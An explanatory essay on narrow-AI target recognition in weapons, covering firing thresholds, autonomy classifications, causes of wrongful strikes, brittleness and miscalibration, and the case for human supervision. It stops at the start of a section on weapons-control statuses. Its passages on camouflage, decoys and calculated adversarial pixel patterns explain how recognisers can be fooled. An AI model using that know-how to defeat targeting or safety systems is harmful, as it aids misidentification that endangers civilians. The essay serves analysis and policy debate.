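# When narrow AI in weapons picks the wrong target, and the case for human-supervised targeting

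## Weapons that recognise targets, and what counts as a wrongful engagement

Some weapons use software to compare sensor data with a stored description of a target, and attack when the two match. One example, the US Navy's Phalanx, entered service in 1980. It is a radar-guided gun that finds, tracks and fires at incoming airborne threats without an operator's input. Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that armed forces have mostly used such weapons against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians, and that machine learning is now widening the range of both targets and places.

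The software is narrow AI, which means it does one bounded task, in this case recognising or tracking certain targets, and has no wider understanding of the scene. A soldier who sees a tractor in a field knows something about farms and what tractors are for, while the weapon's target recogniser, which labels what the sensors detect, relies only on patterns in the sensor data. A wrongful engagement is an attack by a weapon on a person or object that the commander did not mean to attack or that the law protects.

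### From the sensor to the attack

In a hypothetical case, an operator sends a drone to search an area five kilometres by four for armoured vehicles. The area contains a road, several farms and the edge of a village, and enemy armour is somewhere in it.

The drone's camera, perhaps with a heat sensor, records a stream of images of the ground below. Detection software marks the regions of each image that stand out from the background as possible objects. The recogniser gives each region a label, such as "armoured vehicle" or "lorry", and a confidence score, usually a number between 0 and 1. (Many current programs detect and label in one pass.) Control software then compares the score with a firing threshold that people set before launch. If an "armoured vehicle" scores above the threshold, the drone tracks it from image to image and dives at it; otherwise, the drone flies on.

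The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, describes the same mechanism in general terms in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensor readings, such as heat, shape, movement or weight, trigger the use of force when they fit a generalised "target profile", for instance the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. A match does not establish whose vehicle it is, who is inside, or whether they are still fighting. The weapon can take those facts into account only if someone has found a way to express them in sensor data, which is much harder for surrender than for a vehicle's tracks and turret.

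### The firing threshold

Suppose there are 20 enemy armoured vehicles and 200 other vehicles on the land (these numbers are invented), and the operator has enough drones to attack everything that passes the threshold.

| Firing threshold | Armoured vehicles attacked (of 20) | Armoured vehicles missed | Other vehicles attacked (of 200) | Share of attacks on the wrong vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
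| 0.9 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 17 | 3 | 6 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 1 | 24 | 56% |

Each armoured vehicle the weapon misses is a false negative, a real target it fails to label. Each tractor or bus it attacks is a false positive, something it wrongly labels a target. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 makes the weapon attack seven more armoured vehicles and 23 more objects that are not targets. No threshold eliminates both errors, because the scores of the two groups overlap, with a few camouflaged tanks scoring lower than a few combine harvesters. A better sensor or recogniser can shrink the overlap, whereas moving the threshold only reduces one error by increasing the other.

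The last column also depends on what is on the ground. If *d* is the share of real targets that pass the threshold, *f* is the share of other objects that pass it, and *T* and *O* are the numbers of real targets and other objects, then the share of attacks on the wrong vehicle is *fO* / (*fO* + *dT*). At a threshold of 0.7 in the table, *d* is 0.85 and *f* is 0.03, and the formula gives 26%. If most of the armour leaves overnight and only two armoured vehicles remain, the same drone with the same software makes 78% of its attacks on the wrong vehicle. Judging whether a false-alarm rate of 3% is low enough therefore requires knowing how many harmless objects the drone will fly over for each real target.

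If the score were the true probability *p* that the object is an armoured vehicle, the threshold could be set by comparing expected harms. The expected harm of attacking is (1 − *p*)*W*, where *W* is the harm of a wrongful attack. The expected harm of holding fire is *pM*, where *M* is the harm of letting a real target go. Attacking has the lower expected harm when *p* exceeds *W* / (*W* + *M*). Someone who considers a wrongful attack nine times as bad as a missed target would set the threshold at 0.9, and someone who considers the two equally bad would set it at 0.5. In practice the score is often a poor guide to the probability, and fewer than nine in ten of the objects that score 0.9 may be armoured vehicles. Even so, choosing a threshold means weighing the two harms against each other, whether or not anyone does so deliberately.

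It also shows why never firing when in doubt can lead to harm, since a tank that the drone does not attack may shell someone an hour later. The US Department of Defense openly accepts this trade-off in its policy on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). Under the policy, minimising failure means reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, not reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

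### What IFF can and cannot establish

Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems use radio to identify friendly vehicles. An interrogator sends a coded challenge, and a transponder that holds the right codes answers correctly. A valid answer is good evidence that the vehicle is friendly, but silence is weak evidence of anything. The silent vehicle may be hostile, but it may also be a friendly one with a broken transponder, out-of-date codes or a hill in the way, or a civilian bus that never carried a transponder. IFF can therefore only sort vehicles into "friend" and "unknown", and the judgement that one is an enemy has to rest on other evidence.

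An interrogator on the drone over the farmland would lower the risk of fratricide, an attack on one's own or allied forces, when those forces carry working transponders. It would not protect the farm traffic. A query is also a radio transmission, so a drone that keeps radio silence cannot send one, and some drones now avoid transmitting. The half-dozen or so that flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 gave off no radio signals, according to *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

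### Hand-written rules and learned recognisers

Engineers can write a recogniser's rules by hand. For example, an object might count as an armoured vehicle if it is six to ten metres long, has a hot engine and returns a strong radar echo. Engineers can also train a program on many thousands of labelled images, adjusting its internal numbers until its labels mostly match the human ones. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) describe a shift from hand-written rules to training in the software that supports military decisions, and find trained recognition in some newer weapons too. Their example is the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose maker advertises an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 frames of target images.

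Wood and colleagues point out that those 800,000 frames would last between about four and nine hours as film, and they doubt that this is enough for a weapon meant to destroy vehicles and probably kill their crews. The comparison is rough, as they partly concede, because carefully chosen stills from many places can be more varied than one long film, so the number of frames alone is weak evidence either way.

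Someone reading a hand-written targeting rule can notice, before anyone fires, that a large combine harvester satisfies it. A learned recogniser has no hand-written rule to read, so its makers have to infer from tests what it responds to, but it usually copes better with odd angles, shadow and partial cover. Both kinds are narrow and can't recognise an ambulance or a white flag unless a programmer or a set of training images covered it. Both can also be brittle, meaning that they perform well until conditions change and then perform much worse. A weapon can choose its own target without trained software, and the ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. Among cheap trained systems, the Hindustan Times describes "narrow classifiers", programs trained to recognise a single class of object, which run on consumer computer boards and still let a drone make the final choice.

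### Who decides: four arrangements

The same recogniser can be used in weapons that divide tasks between people and machines quite differently. The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The ICRC similarly defines it as a weapon that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention.

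*A person chooses from a machine's list.* Software scans the drone's video and flags eleven possible armoured vehicles, and an officer picks three for the artillery. Sari distinguishes this kind of software, called decision support, by its lack of direct physical effect. It informs a decision to use force, and at least one layer of human decision comes between its output and an explosion. His examples include Project Maven, the US programme that detects and classifies objects in video and satellite imagery for analysts. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes these tools. A false positive on the list becomes a wrongful engagement only if the officer accepts it.

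With last-mile guidance, the operator designates a vehicle on the screen and software steers the drone through the final approach, holding its lock even if jamming cuts the radio link. The Hindustan Times reports that Russia and Ukraine both use this routinely. In tests that Ukraine's defence ministry ran in September 2026, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The ICRC does not count locking on to a pre-defined target as autonomy in the relevant sense, and the US directive classes such a weapon as "semi-autonomous".

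*The weapon selects the target, and a person can stop the attack.* The drone selects a vehicle, sends back a picture and attacks unless the operator cancels. The Department of Defense calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and its design must let the operator end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The directive still classes it as autonomous because nobody has to approve the attack. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons now in use have a human operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene. Mines are the obvious exception.

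*The weapon selects the target on its own.* The operator gives the drone an area and a class of target, and nobody can call it back because it has no communication link. The Zaporizhzhia drones flew this way. Investigators found video cameras in the wreckage but no antennas for communicating with an operator.

Military writers often speak of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* matches these phrases to semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons. The phrases don't show where the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous lies. Under the US directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. So the drone that searches twenty square kilometres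 for armoured vehicles is autonomous. If the operator had spotted a column of six tanks and sent the drone against it, the weapon would be semi-autonomous, even though software would still pick which of the six to hit.

The two definitions seem to classify some munitions differently. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes munitions that release smaller ones over a group of targets that people have selected. Each smaller munition then picks its own target within the group. These weapons look semi-autonomous under the American definition. The ICRC lists sensor-fused munitions, a related type that fires when its sensors find a match, among weapons that meet its definition of autonomy or have modes that do. Readers of a government's claim that it "does not use autonomous weapons" therefore need to know which definition it is using.

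A weapon's classification depends on tactics as well as hardware. US policy counts a homing missile that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous if its users' procedures make it likely that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on. The same missile fired into a crowded area would lose the basis for that label. The Hindustan Times notes that a drone with last-mile guidance and one that chooses its own targets can look the same from outside, with the same airframe, camera and computer. Wood and colleagues use "last mile" more loosely, extending it to weapons that make the final selection themselves within tight limits set in advance, which would give some autonomous weapons a reassuring name.

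People make some of the targeting decisions even for a weapon that selects its own targets. Sari describes target selection in NATO doctrine as a process that narrows in stages, in which staff propose candidates, check the intelligence, test them against the law and the rules of engagement (the commander's directives on the use of force), and rank them. Before an attack, the people carrying it out must still establish that the object in front of them is the approved target. In the running example, people have chosen the class of target, the area and the threshold, and the recogniser makes this final check with far less information than a headquarters has.

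The American definitions date from January 2023 and may not last. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

### Wrongful engagements by victim and by cause

A wrongful engagement may hit the attacker's own side, as when the drone strikes a friendly armoured vehicle that has strayed over the boundary. It may also hit civilians, at whom international humanitarian law forbids directing attacks, or the people or property of a neutral state. Other victims may be enemy soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. They are the hardest group for a recogniser, because the same person can be a lawful target one minute and protected the next. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people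 would not risk unlawful attacks on civilians and on wounded, sick or surrendering combatants. The ICRC is campaigning for a ban on such weapons, but its point about changing status does not depend on the ban. Restricting the drone to vehicles does not wholly avoid the problem, because a tank is still correctly recognised as an armoured vehicle when its crew is climbing out with raised hands.

The causes fall into four kinds, and it matters which one is at work, because each calls for a different repair.

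A wrong label is the false positive in the table, as when the recogniser classifies a harvester as a tank. Better training or a higher threshold may reduce these errors.

In a wrong-data error, the system labels the object correctly but relies on some other fact that is false or out of date. For example, the map puts the search boundary a kilometre too far east, or nobody has entered a friendly unit's new position. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while and then returned to ordinary service before the strike. A recogniser that labels it "bus" is correct throughout, but the bus was a lawful target only while it was carrying soldiers.

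A miss is a failure of guidance. The Hindustan Times, drawing on a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the drone at Zaporizhzhia most likely aimed at propane tanks, a type of object its software had been trained to recognise. But it hit the wall of an apartment building, and three people died. More accurate recognition software would probably not have changed the outcome.

A bad order produces a wrongful attack even though every part of the machine works. For example, an officer might draw the search area around an inhabited village, or set the target class to "vehicles" because the enemy has begun to use pick-up trucks. The US term "unintended engagement" fits this case poorly. The Department of Defense applies it to force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including excessive collateral damage. If a commander knowingly sends a weapon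 against a protected target and the weapon hits it, the engagement is both intended and wrongful. Conversely, if the drone misidentifies an enemy supply lorry as a tank and destroys it, the lorry is an unintended target, but the law may not protect it.

The department's list of possible causes of failure includes human error, software faults, jamming, decoys and unforeseen situations, and several of these can affect a single flight. The operators at Zaporizhzhia had launched their drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. Whether that was a lawful target depends on who was using it and for what, so the miss may have followed a bad order.

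## Why target recognition fails outside the conditions it was built for

Some wrong labels happen by chance, as when a tree hides half a tank, but others follow from a change that affects nearly every image the recogniser receives. A brittle program can label almost every vehicle correctly in testing, then mislabel most of them when snow falls or the maker fits a cheaper camera. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former US Navy aviator, wrote in 2020 that brittleness occurs when an algorithm "cannot generalize or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions", as quoted in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

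### How brittleness differs from other failures

A recogniser can be inaccurate without being brittle. If it misses three tanks in ten in both June and January, a commander can allow for that. A brittle recogniser might miss one in ten in June and seven in ten in January, and the commander could not predict the January rate from the June one.

A brittle recogniser can fail even though its hardware is sound, its code is unaltered and it runs exactly as it did in its tests. In a mechanical breakdown, by contrast, something physical has stopped working, and a repair restores the earlier performance. In a hack, an enemy has tampered with the software, the training data or the radio link. Some cases fall in between. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the US military's Project Maven in 2026, told The Wire China that a drop of ocean spray can interfere with tracking on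 a drone boat that has only one camera. The camera still works, but the image no longer looks like the ones the program was trained on.

The usual cause of brittleness is distribution shift, a difference between the data engineers used to train and test a system and the data it receives in use. If *y* is the true kind of object and *x* is its image, the chance of a particular pair is *P*(*y*) × *P*(*x* | *y*), which is how common that kind of object is times how likely it is to produce that image. Either factor can change. In the earlier example, when most of the armour left the farmland overnight, only *P*(*y*) changed, and the drone still attacked the same share of each group (85% and 3%).

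Snow changes how a tank looks, which changes *P*(*x* | *y*) and therefore the two rates. Suppose that in snow the drone attacks only 40% of armoured vehicles and 8% of other vehicles (these numbers are also invented). With 20 armoured vehicles and 200 others on the land, it attacks 8 armoured vehicles and 16 others. Two-thirds of its attacks are now on the wrong vehicle, up from 26%. Every drone with the same software is likely to make the same mistakes that day (a correlated failure), so sending more drones multiplies the wrongful attacks.

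### A new viewpoint and a new sensor

In 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program had done well under ideal conditions, with data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time.

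Someone who has seen a missile launcher from the side can usually work out what it would look like from above, because they think of it as a solid object. A recogniser trained on images from one angle has learned the patterns of edges, shading and proportion in those images. From above, the wheels and raised tube disappear, leaving a long thin rectangle that may look more like a lorry's trailer than anything the program learned to label as a missile launcher.

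The test clearly shows brittleness, but it is a poor guide to the cause because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. Simpson also gave no accuracy figure for the first set of data, so outsiders can't work out how far performance fell. Military Times later wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson described only an experiment with new sensor data. The result is useful as an illustration, but it is five years old and the program was never a fielded weapon.

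### Terrain, season and Maven's accuracy

Project Maven has had much the same trouble with terrain and weather. Its team trained the first algorithms on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), but the first place it deployed them looked different. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, mentioned more scrub and fewer buildings, as well as animals that were missing from some of the training videos. The team updated the software six times in about eight days.

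Manson says that algorithms which had become good enough in the desert later recognised almost nothing in the Philippines. In Ukraine they failed to recognise tanks, could not distinguish tanks whose turrets had been blown off, and failed on objects in snow. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, also gives a figure for the first deployment in Somalia. The best-known accuracy figure, roughly 60%, appears in both Military Times and *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

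| Place and time | Reported result | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East, December 2017, video from a small drone | About 60% of objects correct, then about 80% just over a week later | Government Executive |
| Somalia, first deployment | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Philippines, no date given | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, during the war with Russia | 10% to 30%, rising after retraining | The Wire China |
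| No place or date given, published 2024 | About 60%, against 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility | Military Times |

The two figures of 60% come from different measurements. In 2017 the program was labelling people, cars and types of building in drone video. The later figure was reported alongside a score for analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The corps began testing Maven for targeting in 2020, so the test behind the later figure probably took place between 2020 and early 2024. Military Times attributes the numbers to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Neither Military Times nor The Batch gives the test's date, how many images it used, or whether the analysts and the software were tested on the same ones.

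The meaning of "accuracy" in these reports is also unclear. It could be the share of real tanks that the software found, or the share of its detections that were real tanks, and a program can do well on one and badly on the other. The Somalia figure is explicitly about detections, so it need not contradict the 60% that officials announced at about the same time.

Manson reports that the Maven team struggled to say whether its algorithms did better or worse than people, partly because nobody had measured how well people did. The team also thought the comparison was unfair because the software could search far more territory than any analyst and pass on what it found for checking. The gap between 60% and 84% is therefore weak evidence about how people and machines compare in general. The drop to 30% or below is better supported, since the accounts describe it in several settings. But these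 accounts are not independent, because Kraus is reviewing Manson's book, The Wire China interviewed her, and she probably wrote the Bloomberg report too.

*A Search and Detection Autonomous Drone System* (2022) isolates the effect of weather more cleanly in a small experiment. It tested two image-recognition networks that look for people from the air, first on ordinary images and then on the same images with artificial falling snow added. The weaker network's accuracy fell from 73% to 58%. The stronger one, a deeper design called a ResNet, fell only from 94% to 90%, but its errors rose from 5.7% of images to 10.3%, nearly twice as many. The test covered only heights of less than 30 metres, and real snow also hides shapes and changes the temperature of surfaces.

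### Objects that are not on the list

A recogniser usually has a fixed list of classes. If engineers train it on pictures of tanks, lorries and cars, it learns to give every image one of those three labels. When a drone using it flies over a combine harvester, the program may have no label for "something else".

A wrong answer can also get a high confidence score because of how the score is calculated. Many networks compute a raw score *z* for each class and convert the scores into numbers that add up to 1, with the formula *p*<sub>k</sub> = e<sup>*z*<sub>k</sub></sup> / Σ e<sup>*z*<sub>j</sub></sup>. Suppose the harvester gets raw scores of 4.0 for "tank", 1.5 for "lorry" and 0.5 for "car". The formula turns these into 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, so the score for "tank" passes a firing threshold of 0.7. If the evidence for every class were much weaker, with raw scores of 1.0, −1.5 and −2.5, the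 result for "tank" would still be 0.90, because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores. It measures how much more the object resembles a tank than a lorry, but loses the information that the object doesn't look much like either.

Engineers can partly fix this by scoring each class separately, so that every score can be low at once, or by adding a class called "other" and training it on pictures of harvesters, buses and garden sheds. Both help with the objects that someone thought to include. But the system learns "other" from training pictures too, and it can still classify an object unlike any of those pictures as a target.

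The problem extends to the condition of an object. One example is Maven's failure with destroyed tanks in Ukraine. A hull without a turret is still a tank in one sense, but it is no longer worth attacking. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) describes the reverse case. If enemy fighters unlawfully use one school bus or ambulance, a system that learns from the episode might treat all school buses and ambulances as military objectives. The example is hypothetical and assumes that someone feeds the episode back into training without a correction, but recognisers ordinarily generalise from few examples in this way.

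### Cues from the background

During training, a network learns to use any pattern that reduces its errors on the training images, whether or not the pattern has anything to do with the object. If nearly all the pictures of tanks were taken in a desert and nearly all the pictures of tractors in green fields, sand is an excellent predictor of "tank". A network that relies on sand will score well on test pictures from the same collection, but it will miss tanks in green fields, and a weapon that uses it may attack tractors on dry ground.

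Maven's failure in the Philippines fits this explanation, since Manson notes that the background there was largely green. But she says the objects were different too, so it's unclear how much of the failure came from the background and how much from unfamiliar vehicles. An experimenter could separate the two by pasting the same vehicles onto images of desert, grass and snow and checking whether the labels change.

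Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that people who use an opaque recogniser may not know which mistakes it could make, and so cannot set limits on its use that would prevent them. An officer who knows that the software scored 95%, but not that it relies on sand, has no reason to keep it away from dry farmland. Testing reduces that ignorance, but how many tests would be enough is a separate problem.

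### High confidence in wrong answers

A recogniser is well calibrated if, for example, it correctly labels about nine in ten of the objects it scores at 0.9. Simpson considered poor calibration the most worrying part of the Air Force test. The program was right about a quarter of the time, but he said it "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He may have meant that its average score was about 0.9, or that it gave high scores to nine objects in ten. Either way, the scores gave almost no sign of its errors.

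This undermines the firing threshold. If only a quarter of the objects above a threshold of 0.9 are real targets, and a wrongful attack counts as nine times as bad as a missed target, the expected harm is 0.75 × 9 = 6.75 for each attack and 0.25 for holding fire. A drone that correctly followed its instructions and attacked would cause 27 times as much expected harm as one that held fire.

Engineers can reduce overconfidence by dividing the raw scores by a constant before converting them. Dividing the harvester's scores by 2 lowers its "tank" score from 0.90 to 0.68, just under the threshold of 0.7. But engineers choose the constant by comparing the program's scores with known answers, which they have only for conditions they already have data on. A constant that corrects the scores over desert may leave them far too high over snow. A separate program can also flag images that look unlike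 the training data and leave them unlabeled. This turns some false positives into misses, which is worthwhile when civilians are nearby but not when a tank is approaching.

### Camouflage, decoys and misleading patterns

An enemy can work out what a recogniser responds to and deliberately counter it, most simply with camouflage. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works better in large offensives, when vehicles have to leave cover. He is speaking from his company's experience and gives no test data, but he has little commercial reason to understate what its product can do.

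Camouflage mainly causes drones to overlook real targets, but it can indirectly lead to wrongful attacks. A unit whose drones keep flying past hidden tanks will be tempted to lower the firing threshold, which also makes the drones more likely to attack harvesters.

A decoy fools a recogniser by imitating the features it uses to identify a target. In late 2020 the 18th Airborne Corps and a Marine force held the first of a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to C4ISRNET, they used satellite images and an algorithm to identify an inflatable tank in the open at an army base, and the system passed the data to a Marine missile system. The inflatable tank stood in for a real one, so its detection counted as a success, but in a war it would be a false positive. A decoy has to match only what the sensor measures, which means shape and colour for a camera, heat for an infrared sensor,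 and an echo for radar. Combining sensors therefore makes deception more expensive, though a drone cheap enough to lose may carry only one.

Adversarial patterns are changes calculated to push the recogniser towards a wrong label. They can be almost invisible to a person because the effects of tiny changes to many pixels add up. In a simplified recogniser, the lead of "tank" over "lorry" is a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses, Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub>. If an attacker changes each pixel by a small amount ε, always in the direction that lowers the sum, the lead falls by ε × Σ |*w*<sub>i</sub>|. For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, that sum has 307,200 terms. If the weights average only 0.00001 in size, changing each pixel by one brightness level out of 255 lowers the lead by about 3, which is more than the harvester's lead of 2.5. Real networks are more complicated, but they often respond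 in a similar way to small changes to a given image.

The pattern exploits the recogniser without altering its code, so it is not a hack. An enemy who cannot get into the drone's computer cannot change individual pixels, and would have to paint or print something on the vehicle that works from different distances and angles and in different light. That is much harder than fooling a program with a digital file. Viveros Álvarez warns that such attacks could lead a system to classify civilian infrastructure as a military objective. That is possible, but an army would more obviously use them to make its own tanks look like something else. Osborn, in *Warfare Commander Says AI Will Dominate Future Hyperactive Battlefield*, quotes a prediction that deception will matter more as sensors fill the battlefield and that "enemies will try to spoof algorithms". The same passage mentions corruption of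 the training data, which would be tampering.

### Why military data makes it worse

Armies often can't fix a weakness by collecting more pictures, as a driverless car company can by filming more streets. Defense One points out that pictures of pedestrians and streetlights from many angles are much easier to get than pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles. The pictures armies do have tend to be of one type, such as overhead views, because those were useful in earlier wars. The Simpson test failed in the way one would expect from such a collection.

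Footage also has to be usable, and someone has to label each image, before it can serve as training data. Manson says the Maven team had several years of old video it couldn't use, because it was in storage and the team couldn't integrate it with current systems. For labelling, the team first tried volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes scrawled expletives on the pictures, and then a series of companies, with mixed results. A $700 million contract from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversees part of the project, now covers labelling alone.

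Synthetic training data, artificial pictures that engineers generate from real ones, can fill some gaps. Synthetic pictures of a missile from overhead might well have helped Simpson's program. But engineers have to know what the enemy's missile looks like and think of the conditions in advance, so the technique helps least with surprises. Viveros Álvarez adds that artificial data is often inaccurate because it only imitates real data.

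The battlefield also changes in response to the weapon. Once drones start to find tanks, crews add netting, park under trees or put out decoys, and older training images become less useful. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes Arthur Holland Michel, then a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who expects that there will "always" be more variability on the battlefield than in the training sample. This strong claim is easier to defend for a war than for a factory or a motorway, where nobody is trying to change the scene.

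Testing cannot cover every case. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on checking image classifiers before operational use, notes that engineers can list the ways an ordinary machine may fail but cannot test a classifier on every possible image. They therefore judge the model on a finite set of test images. An army that buys a model from someone else may also know little about the data used to build it, which makes its weak points harder to guess.

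### Larger models and small drones

Target recognition may fail partly because the models are small and narrowly trained. A vision-language model learns from very large numbers of images paired with text, and can answer questions about a picture in words rather than choosing from a short list of classes. It can answer "a combine harvester" when asked what is in the field, which would remove the crudest form of the unfamiliar-class problem.

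There is some evidence that broader training helps. The Next Web (2019) described ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 unaltered photographs that models of the time misread in about 98% of cases. Its makers had chosen the pictures because they fooled such models, so that figure is a poor guide to the models' error rate on ordinary photographs. Two years later OpenAI's CLIP, a model trained on about 400 million captioned images from the web, classified most of the pictures correctly. But they show everyday things, which are common in web images, while infrared images of air-defence vehicles seen from above are much rarer there.

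*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) goes further and claims that deep neural networks, including the large general-purpose ones called foundation models, cannot solve tasks outside the distribution of their training data. This is too strong. The ResNet in the snow experiment still classified nine images in ten correctly, and CLIP did well on pictures that earlier networks had got wrong. The paper's example is more persuasive as a warning about scarce training data. It cites the poor accuracy of foundation models in languages other than English, especially Arabic, and criticises their use on intercepted communications in Gaza. The models' size did not make up for the shortage of examples in those languages, and the same could be true of images of rare weapons.

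A large model also needs a computer with enough memory to run it. Maven's first algorithms ran on the computers that received the drone's video. A drone that keeps radio silence can't send video back, so it has to carry its own computer, which draws power from the battery and uses weight that could go to a larger battery or warhead. A vision-language model with seven billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, or 3.5 gigabytes if engineers compress it to half a byte each. A small detection network with three million parameters needs about six megabytes at two bytes each.

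Speed is the tighter limit. Such a model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each piece of input, so an image divided into a thousand pieces takes about 14 trillion operations. A board that sustains ten trillion operations a second would take 1.4 seconds to process that image, and a drone flying at 30 metres a second covers 42 metres in that time. A small network might need ten billion operations per image and could process hundreds of images a second on the same board.

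These figures are rough, and they don't rule the idea out. Smaller vision-language models exist, a large drone can carry a better computer, and the weapon could run the large model just once, to check a target the small network had already found. Engineers can also use a large model on the ground to label pictures, then train a small one on the labels. The small network will learn some of what the large one learned, though it has less capacity to store it. Running a fast general-purpose model on board still looks difficult for the cheap drones that run narrow classifiers on consumer boards.

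Vision-language models may be more useful before the drone takes off. *Beyond Benchmarks* uses them to look for systematic failures of a classifier under real-world conditions, because existing methods include a manual step that makes them hard to scale. If such a tool showed that a recogniser tends to fail on vehicles in long shadow, engineers could collect more images like that. But it could search only existing images, and it would miss some kinds of failure.

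### Whether more data cures brittleness

Those who think better training data largely solves the problem can cite Simpson, who blamed the Air Force for the 25% result because it had supplied the wrong training data, and did not think it should stop pursuing automatic target detection. Maven's results also support their view. Its accuracy rose from about 60% to about 80% in just over a week in 2017. After the failures in Ukraine, the Maven team gathered images of the Russian tanks lined up on the route to Kyiv and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms, and the scores began to recover.

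In the best version of this case, an army needs a recogniser to work only on a particular front, in the current season, against the equipment the enemy has there. This is a much smaller collection of scenes, and the software can keep up with changes if units send back new pictures every week. The set of targets can also be small. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at West Point, says that machine learning helps with masses of data if the objects have definable signatures, and a tank has a more definable signature than a fighter in civilian clothes.

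People also make mistakes. The analysts who scored 84% were wrong about one time in six. Kraus recounts a live raid in which a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, reports that AI has raised the accuracy of strikes by Ukraine's FPV drones, which a pilot steers through a video feed, from 30–50% to around 80%. Those figures don't measure recognition, though. Much of the gain may come from software that holds a lock on a vehicle the pilot has chosen, in which case it is little evidence of whether software can choose the vehicle.

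I am convinced by the argument that a narrow, constantly updated recogniser would be less brittle, but less convinced that this would eliminate the problem.

 

Retraining takes time, and Manson notes that commanders most want the software's speed in the opening days of a war. At that point they also have the fewest pictures of the enemy's equipment in that terrain.

More data has not always been enough, even when time was available. In 2023 the US military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels and train algorithms on them, and it eventually showed the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a program that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Yet Manson has learned of many problems, and says that accuracy is still not where anyone would want it despite an enormous amount of data. These problems arose even though ships at sea might seem an easy case, as large objects against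 a plain background. The Modern War Institute says more generally that algorithms learn finer distinctions from more data, but not indefinitely.

An average error rate can hide failures in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose that 95% of the test images come from familiar conditions, where the recogniser is wrong 5% of the time, and 5% come from unfamiliar ones, where it is wrong 75% of the time. The overall error rate is 8.5%. Adding more training images of the familiar conditions might lower it to 6%, an apparent improvement of almost a third, but the recogniser would still be wrong 75% of the time on a day when every scene is unfamiliar. Extra data helps when it covers the conditions that cause the errors, so someone has to know what those conditions are.

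Each round of retraining also produces a different program, which may lack an ability the old one had. Wood and Rebera note that reviewers may not finish examining one version before the next replaces it when developers retrain a model every few weeks or months. An army that updates its recogniser weekly to keep up with changes at the front has to choose between testing each version thoroughly and fielding it while it is still current.

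Maven's improvement also depended on people. When the software mislabelled an object in 2017, an analyst looking at the same video corrected it, and the correction helped train the next version. A drone that selects its own target, sends nothing back and destroys itself on impact leaves analysts with nothing to correct. Its makers may not learn that it hit a tractor unless somebody inspects the wreckage.

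## What "weapons free" permits and what it assumes about the machine

During a battle, commanders can change how sure a crew or a weapon must be before firing, even though they cannot retrain a target recogniser they doubt. Air defenders do this with a standing order called the weapons control status, which has three settings: hold, tight and free. "Weapons free" means that a crew may fire at a contact (an object their sensors have detected) without knowing what it is, as long as nothing shows it to be friendly.

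### Hold, tight and free

The American definitions appear in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), an air-defence manual for all the armed services. Under weapons hold, units may "only fire in self-defense or when ordered by proper higher authority". Under weapons tight, the normal status, they may "only fire on targets identified as hostile in accordance with current ROE" (rules of engagement). Under weapons free, they may fire on "any target not positively identified as friendly", still within the ROE.

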